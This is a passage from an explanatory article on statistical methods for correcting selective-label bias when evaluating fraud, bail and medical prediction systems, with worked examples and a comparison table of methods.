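Suppose the insurer skipped 450 of its lowest-scoring escalated claims to make room for the audit. About 15% of those claims are fraudulent, so investigators would miss about 68 frauds. They would find about 18 in an audit sample stratified by score, so the insurer would catch around 50 fewer frauds in that round.

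The audit could still be a good investment. Suppose a missed fraud costs as much as 20 investigations, so the 50 lost frauds cost as much as 1,000 investigations. The audit reveals that about 10% of the 1,000 claims just below the threshold are fraudulent. Investigating all 1,000 would catch 100 frauds, which is worth 2,000 investigations, for a net gain of 1,000. If the insurer hired enough people to do this, it would recover the cost of the audit in one round and gain the same amount in every later round.

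The 135 reviews would provide just enough evidence for that decision. They would put the fraud rate between roughly 5% and 15%, and investigating those claims is worthwhile if the rate is above 5%. But if a missed fraud cost only as much as five investigations, the insurer would need a rate above 20% to lower its threshold. The pilot would probably have shown that the rate was well below that, and the insurer could have stopped after the pilot. An organisation should therefore work out which results would change its decision before choosing how many cases to review.

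Random reviews can also lead directly to improvements. Farahat's model missed some remote jobs whose text gave no clue that they were remote. Most of these gave their location simply as "United States", and employers had marked 98.6% of all postings with that location as remote. Adding a rule for that location raised recall from 45% to 72%. At the IRS, the random audits supply the training data for the targeted ones, so cutting the random audits to save time could eventually make the targeted ones worse.

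The objection is stronger when reviews burden the people being reviewed. In the tax simulation, 53.1% of the fully random audits found almost nothing, and each of those would have put a largely compliant taxpayer through a long examination. Concentrating the audits on riskier returns cut that share to 37.6%, about one percentage point higher than under the greedy method. The agency could also compensate taxpayers for the burden of being audited.

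Language models can do some of the reading. In Farahat's procedure, a person who can't read every sampled record reads all those the language model marks as positive or ambiguous, plus a random sample of the rest, because the language model will miss things too. Once an organisation has a reasonable estimate, it can also cut back to a small permanent sample and return to a larger one when it changes the threshold, replaces the model or finds more misses than expected.

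## Correcting the bias in records that already exist

Sometimes an organisation can't draw an audit sample. The insurer may have deleted its files on old claims, and no reviewer can find out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The organisation then has only a log of cases that people chose to review for their own reasons. Statisticians have several ways to correct the bias in such a log, but each relies on an assumption about the unreviewed cases that can't be checked from the log alone.

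### Assuming that reviewed cases resemble the rest

The Begg–Greenes correction is named after the two researchers who proposed it for diagnostic tests. It produced the corrected figures for the hypothetical cancer scan, which lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57%.

For the insurer, let *T* be 1 if the software escalated a claim and 0 if it didn't. As before, *Y* is 1 if the claim needs action and *R* is 1 if someone reviewed it. Recall is P(*T* = 1 | *Y* = 1), and by Bayes' rule it equals

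P(*T* = 1)·P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 1) / [P(*T* = 1)·P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 1) + P(*T* = 0)·P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = 0)]

The insurer knows what share of claims the software escalated, but not the fraud rate in a group that investigators only partly reviewed. The correction uses the rate among the reviewed claims in each group instead:

P(*Y* = 1 | *T*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *T*, *R* = 1)

This is the missing-at-random condition, which here means that review is unrelated to fraud within each group.

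Suppose investigators reviewed all 1,000 escalated claims, and also 300 of the 9,000 unescalated ones after complaints. They found that 300 of the escalated claims and 30 of the others needed action. The correction applies the 10% rate from the complaints to all 9,000 unescalated claims and estimates 900 missed frauds. Recall comes out at

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

In fact there are 180 missed frauds, and recall is 62.5%. The correction fails because people complain about claims that look suspicious. Without it, the insurer would have estimated recall at 300/330, or 91%, which is 28 points too high. The corrected estimate is 37.5 points too low, so the correction made the error larger.

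Recording which claims drew a complaint would not make the correction computable. The unescalated claims would split into 300 with a complaint, all of which investigators reviewed, and 8,700 without, none of which they reviewed. Review would then be unrelated to fraud within each group, but the formula would need a fraud rate for the 8,700, and that rate is zero divided by zero. The same problem arises if investigators never review an unescalated claim.

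The correction can be computed from a few reviews, but so few don't make it reliable. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extended the method to three prostate screening tests by grouping men by their combination of results. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, because software had detected a lesion on his scan. The method applies his biopsy result to the other 220, so it counts either all of them or none of them as having significant cancer. Sensitivity barely changed after the correction, so presumably his biopsy found no significant cancer. The paper recommends giving the reference test to a random share of people with negative results.

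Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected estimate can depend heavily on a few patients even when the assumption holds. In their scan example, 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 57%. It would be 77% if 2 had cancer, 87% if 1 did, and 100% if none did. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, about 10% of whom had the reference test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, which is about as imprecise as a study of 100 people who all had the reference test.

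A study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on no missed cases among the women who had the reference test. A single missed case would have cut that to 70%. The nuclear heart scan study's corrected sensitivity of 65% was much more stable because it was based on 32 missed cases. It would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

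### Using more of the record

The missing-at-random condition is more plausible if the groups account for everything that influenced review. But grouping cases by dozens of recorded facts would leave most groups with few cases or none, so analysts use statistical models instead. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which treats selective labels as this kind of missing data, lists the main options. An analyst can model each case's probability of review and weight each reviewed case by the inverse of that probability, or model the answers and use that model to predict the missing ones.

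Doubly robust methods combine a model of which cases get reviewed with a model of the answers. They use the same formula as prediction-powered inference, except that the analyst has to estimate each case's probability of review from the log. The result is right on average in a large sample if either model is right. Neither model corrects the bias if unrecorded complaints led to the reviews, because both then learn from the same unrepresentative claims. The estimated probabilities can also be tiny, which gives some cases enormous weights, as in a badly designed audit.

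### Modelling the unrecorded reasons

A selection model allows for unrecorded reasons but makes assumptions about their form. The approach comes from the economist James Heckman's work in the 1970s. The version for yes-or-no answers gives every claim two hidden scores, one for how suspicious it is and one for how likely someone is to review it. A claim needs action if its suspicion score passes a cut-off, and it gets a review if its review score passes another. Each score depends on both recorded and unrecorded facts. The model assumes that the unrecorded parts of the two scores follow a joint bell curve, and it estimates the correlation between them along with its other parameters.

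If the correlation is zero, the model gives the same answer as Begg–Greenes. If it is positive, the unreviewed claims are more honest than the reviewed ones. For the 9,000 unescalated claims, 30 frauds in 300 reviews could mean any of the following:

| Correlation | Missed frauds | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 25% |
| 0.2 | About 400 | 43% |
| 0.4 | About 170 | 64% |
| 0.6 | About 80 | 79% |

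A correlation just under 0.4 gives the true number, but these 300 reviews fit every row equally well. To estimate the correlation, the insurer needs something that changes how many claims get reviewed but is unrelated to fraud. Suppose it had printed a phone number for complaints on letters to a random half of its customers. If that half made more complaints but a lower share of them involved fraud, the correlation would be positive. If the share stayed at 10%, the correlation would be close to zero.

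Without anything like that, the estimate depends on the shape of the bell curve, and there is no particular reason for fraud to follow one. Even when the assumption is correct, the results can be rough. In Cook's simulation where an unrelated system chose the test cases, the correction lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.85, close to the true 0.83. When the two systems overlapped and the one choosing the cases also had useful information of its own, the uncorrected AUC was 0.68, and the correction raised it only to 0.78. Corrected estimates in that set-up had a standard deviation of almost 0.1, so a single estimate could be far off.

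Lenders have a similar problem because they see repayments only from the applicants they accept. They use methods called reject inference to include rejected applicants in their models. A simple version trains a model on accepted applicants, predicts which rejected ones would have defaulted, adds those predictions to the data as if they were outcomes, and trains again. But the model can't learn anything new about rejected applicants from its own predictions.

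A lender can instead assume that rejected applicants are riskier than their scores suggest. If 5% of accepted applicants with a given score default, it might assume that 10% of rejected applicants with that score would. This could well be closer to the truth, but the lender doubled the rate by judgement rather than estimating it from data. Reject inference is more convincing when the lender finds some real outcomes, such as a credit record showing that a rejected applicant repaid a similar loan elsewhere.

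### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Sometimes one person's decisions reveal outcomes that another's would have hidden. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a method called contraction on this in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It compares an algorithm with human decision-makers without guessing any missing outcomes, and they tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Here is how it works for bail, with invented numbers:

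1. Find the most lenient judge. This judge saw 1,000 defendants and released 900, of whom 180 missed court or were arrested again.
2. Rank those 900 by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Pick a stricter judge to compare with, who also saw 1,000 defendants but released 800.
4. Remove the 100 riskiest defendants from the lenient judge's 900, as if the algorithm had detained them. Suppose 60 of these had got into trouble.
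5. Count the trouble among the remaining 800, which is 180 − 60, or 120 defendants.
6. Compare that with the stricter judge's 800 releases, of whom 140 got into trouble.

At the same release rate, following the algorithm's ranking would have meant 20 fewer defendants getting into trouble. The lenient judge may have noticed things that aren't in the record, but the count is still valid because that judge released all 800 defendants and the court knows what they did afterward.

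The method can't evaluate release rates above the lenient judge's 90%. It also tests a combination of judge and algorithm, because the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained stay detained even if the algorithm would have released them. The estimate depends on one judge's caseload, so it will be noisy unless that judge decided many cases or the analyst can pool cases from several lenient judges.

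The method fails most seriously when lenient and strict judges see different defendants. Suppose the stricter judge works nights, when police bring in people arrested for more serious offences. If those defendants are about a sixth more likely to get into trouble, that alone would explain the gap between 120 and 140, and the gap would be no evidence that the algorithm helped. Random assignment prevents this. If a court instead assigns cases by shift or type of offence, the analyst has to compare judges within the same shift and offence, and assume that their defendants don't differ in other ways.

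Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail with several methods, including one that used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, releasing defendants by predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve this while reducing racial disparities.

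These are the largest gains in a simulation, and they assume that courts would follow the algorithm's ranking. Some of the gain may disappear when judges can overrule it, as Angelova and colleagues found in another city. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that a judge may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge who detains someone with a low risk of missing court may be worried about violence, but that decision would look like a mistake if only missed hearings were counted.

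An insurer could use contraction if its claims handlers refer different shares of similar claims to investigators. Only investigation shows whether a claim is fraudulent, so the insurer would start with the handler who refers the most. If that handler refers 30% of claims and a colleague refers 10%, the insurer can have its software choose the most suspicious third of the first handler's referrals and check whether it catches more fraud than the colleague for the same amount of investigation. This wouldn't show how much fraud there is among claims that neither handler referred, so the insurer still couldn't calculate recall.

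### Treating consistent decisions as answers

Contraction needs people to disagree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* uses the cases where they agree. If almost every expert would dismiss a certain kind of case, nobody will ever observe its outcome, and no weighting can make up for that. The paper proposes to accept the experts' decision as the answer for those cases:

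1. Train a model to predict what the experts decide. The organisation can test this model properly because it has a record of every decision.
2. Find the unreviewed cases that the model gives less than, say, a 5% chance of review.
3. Label these cases as needing no action, and add them to the cases with known outcomes.
4. Train the system on the combined data, using inverse probability weighting for the selection that remains.

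The agreement here is a prediction from past decisions. Several experts don't have to judge the same case.

A test of this method used calls to the Allegheny County child welfare hotline between 2010 and 2014, before the county's risk tool existed. It included only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Whether the county had removed a child from home within two years was known only if staff had investigated the call. On the real data, adding the confident decisions made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model rarely predicted with confidence that staff would dismiss a call.

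The method did help in a second experiment, in which the researchers altered the data so that staff had confidently and correctly dismissed many calls. A model trained only on investigated calls wrongly rated some of the dismissed calls as high risk, and testing it on investigated calls didn't reveal the error. The experiment shows that the method works when confident experts are right, but here they were right because the researchers had altered the data.

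Experts can all be wrong in the same way. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic group that has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to heart specialists. The method would treat the clinicians' consistency as proof that the patients they didn't refer didn't need a referral, and would add the shared mistake to the training data as fact. The paper leaves this risk to future work. The risk is greater in an override log, because people who see the same recommendation may agree only because they all followed it.

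A safer use of the same two models, one of expert decisions and one trained on known outcomes, is to find cases that experts confidently dismiss but the outcome model rates as risky. Either the experts or the outcome model must be wrong about these cases. If the organisation can still review a few of them, it will learn more than it would by accepting the experts' answer.

### Calculating a range instead of a number

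An analyst who doesn't believe any of these assumptions can still calculate the highest and lowest values consistent with the log. If the insurer has reviewed only its escalated claims, anywhere from none to all of the 9,000 others could be fraudulent, so recall is between 3.2% (300/9,300) and 100%. Narrowing this range with the same data requires some assumption.

A weak assumption is enough to limit how many frauds the software could have missed: fraud is no more common below the threshold than just above it. About 15% of the 500 lowest-scoring escalated claims were fraudulent, so under this assumption the software missed at most 1,350 frauds and its recall is at least 18%. Most organisations would accept the assumption if they believe that higher scores indicate a greater risk of fraud.

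The 300 complaint reviews make other limits possible. They found fraud in 10% of claims, and the insurer can assume that fraud among the 8,700 unreviewed claims is some fraction of that:

| Assumed fraud rate among unreviewed claims | Missed frauds | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 30 to 8,730 | 3% to 91% |
| At most 10% | 30 to 900 | 25% to 91% |
| 1% to 10% | 117 to 900 | 25% to 72% |
| 1% to 5% | 117 to 465 | 39% to 72% |
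| 2% to 5% | 204 to 465 | 39% to 60% |

The Begg–Greenes estimate of 25% now appears as the lower limit, which is a sensible reading if people complain mainly about the worst claims. The range in the last row is too narrow. It starts at 2%, but the true fraud rate among the unreviewed claims is 1.7%, so it excludes the true recall of 62.5%. Nobody could detect this error from the log.

Rambachan and colleagues developed a general version of this in 2025. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* describes it as giving bounds on a model's performance under different restrictions on how cases were selected. The analyst still has to choose the restriction.

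One way to choose is to compare the unrecorded factor with recorded ones. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) does this with three measurements for each recorded factor: how much of the remaining variation in the outcome it explains, how strongly it affects selection, and how closely those two effects line up. Suppose the insurer finds that claimant history is its most important recorded factor. If an unrecorded factor would have to matter more than claimant history to overturn the insurer's conclusion, the conclusion is fairly safe. However, the insurer may not have recorded the most important factor, and the complaints are an obvious candidate for one that matters more than claimant history.

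Ranges also narrow when the record contains some of the reasons for selection. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates an upper bound on how badly a medical model could perform on everyone, given its results on the selected patients. In its experiments, the estimates improved as more of the factors behind selection were available, but worked well even with only one.

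### When a wide range is enough to decide

An organisation that only wants to know whether to replace its current rule may not need a narrow range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* assumes that the current rule was right about every unreviewed case, which is the assumption that favours it most. If an alternative still makes fewer errors, it is better whatever the missing answers are.

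For example, suppose the insurer's rule escalates all 1,000 claims of a certain type. Investigators have time to check 700, and find that 600 are honest and 100 fraudulent. The insurer is considering paying all such claims automatically. Among the 700, this would correct 600 false alarms and create 100 misses. In the worst case, all 300 unchecked claims are fraudulent, which adds 300 misses. The new rule would therefore make at least 200 fewer errors than the old one.

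If the current rule fails the paper's test, the method produces a single alternative that is more accurate for each of two groups of people, without widening the gap between the shares of each group that get the decision. These results treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed fraud is as bad as five wasted investigations, the 400 possible misses in the example outweigh the 600 false alarms, and the worst case no longer supports the change.

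The method also requires some known outcomes of both kinds for every type of case, so it can't assess claims that nobody ever reviews. As of the October 2026 draft, the researchers were still developing applications to real data.

Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports on a separate study in which the economist Rambachan analysed 758,027 New York bail decisions. He found that at least 32% of judges made decisions "inconsistent with expected utility maximization", meaning they weren't making the best use of information about risk to pursue a consistent goal. The true share may be much higher, but 32% is enough to suggest that better predictions could help many judges.

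### Asking experts what would have happened

Experts can estimate outcomes that nobody can observe. Shen and colleagues had such estimates for the 1,429 cardiac arrest patients with unobservable outcomes. Each expert read a summary without the patient's name and chose one of seven ranges for the chance of waking and leaving hospital alive, from "no chance" to more than 50%. Most answers were 1% or lower.

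The researchers turned each range into a number, usually its upper end, and averaged the experts' numbers for each patient. They then trained models on two goals at once: predicting the known outcomes of the other 1,068 patients, and matching the experts' averages for the 1,429. A setting controlled how much the second goal counted, and another gave extra weight to known patients who did badly. Three of the resulting models show the effect:

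| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The AUC is almost the same in every row because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. AUC on known outcomes therefore barely distinguishes the models, even though one gave patients with unknown outcomes a far higher chance of recovery than the experts did.

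Moving the models closer to the experts' estimates made the predicted probabilities less accurate for patients with known outcomes. About 68% of those patients recovered, so giving each of them a 68% chance of recovery would produce a Brier score of about 0.22. Both models that used the experts' estimates had higher, and therefore worse, scores. They still ranked these patients well but greatly underestimated their chances of recovery.

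Shen and colleagues present this as a trade-off that a hospital should choose openly. They don't treat agreement with experts as accuracy, because the experts' estimates may be wrong. The experts have spent their careers in a field where doctors stop treatment for patients who seem hopeless, so they have seen few such patients get the chance to recover. Decisions can also depend on whether the chance of recovery is above or below 1%, so an average gap of 5 points is large.

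An organisation that uses this method could test its experts by mixing in cases whose outcomes are known but hidden from them. If the experts estimated a 10% chance of recovery for a group of patients and 30% recovered, the organisation would have good reason to doubt their other estimates. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that those estimates are accurate, since the cases with unknown outcomes may be harder to judge.

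### When the recorded answers are wrong

Nearly all of these corrections assume that reviewers were right about the cases they reviewed. If they weren't, correcting for selection bias can give their errors more weight.

Suppose the insurer works in two regions, each with 5,000 claims, 500 of them escalated. Each region has 150 frauds among its escalated claims and 90 among the rest. Investigators catch every fraud they review, but they wrongly call 1% of honest claims fraudulent in region A and 5% in region B, perhaps because they are suspicious of people who live there. They review all the escalated claims and a random sample of the others, and the insurer weights the sample correctly. On average, it gets these results:

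| | Region A | Region B | Apparent excess in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual frauds | 240 | 240 | None |
| Frauds recorded among escalated claims | 154 | 168 | 9% |
| Estimated frauds among all claims, after weighting | 288 | 478 | 66% |

Removing the selection bias has left the insurer with a much more misleading comparison than the one in its original log. Most claims are honest, so reviewing or representing more of them adds more wrong accusations. If the insurer then sent more investigators to region B, they would record even more fraud there.

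Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found a similar effect in experiments with simulated and real data. They studied methods that choose which cases to label next, including some designed to treat groups more fairly. When labels were wrong more often for one group than another, collecting more of them could increase the bias. Relying on the recorded labels could also misidentify which group was disadvantaged, or make a more biased model look fairer. They tested collecting new data, not correcting an old log, but weighting an old log has the same weakness if it relies on labels with the same kind of error.

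More data of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because it has the same errors. Li and colleagues give the example of an American algorithm that used health spending as a measure of medical need. The spending records were accurate, but they didn't measure how ill patients were. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm put healthier white patients ahead of them.

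The insurer could correct its comparison if it knew how often its investigators made mistakes. After weighting, unescalated claims in region B appear to have a fraud rate of 6.9%. If the insurer planted honest and fraudulent claims there and found that investigators wrongly accused 5% of honest claimants and missed no frauds, the formula for planted errors would give (0.069 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct. But if it measured the 5% as 4%, the formula would give 3%, which is 50% too high. An organisation therefore needs good evidence of its reviewers' error rates before it puts much trust in a correction for selection.

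| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begg–Greenes | Some reviewed cases in every recorded group | Within a group, review is unrelated to the truth | Complaints or hunches led to the reviews, or a group has few or none |
| Selection model | Records on all cases, and ideally something that affects only review | Unrecorded factors follow an assumed pattern, usually a bell curve | The pattern is wrong, or nothing in the data reveals the correlation |
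| Reject inference | Records on rejected cases | Their outcomes follow the model's predictions, perhaps with an adjustment | The adjustment is a guess |
| Contraction | Decision-makers who differ in leniency | They see similar cases | Lenient and strict people handle different cases |
| Expert consistency | A record of every decision | Experts who agree are right | Experts share a mistake or all follow the system |
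| Bounds | Reviewed cases and a count of the rest | None, or a stated limit on how different the rest are | The range is too wide to use, or the limit is wrong |
| Expert estimates | Several experts' judgements on cases with unknown outcomes | Experts can estimate what would have happened | Experts learned from the same distorted experience |
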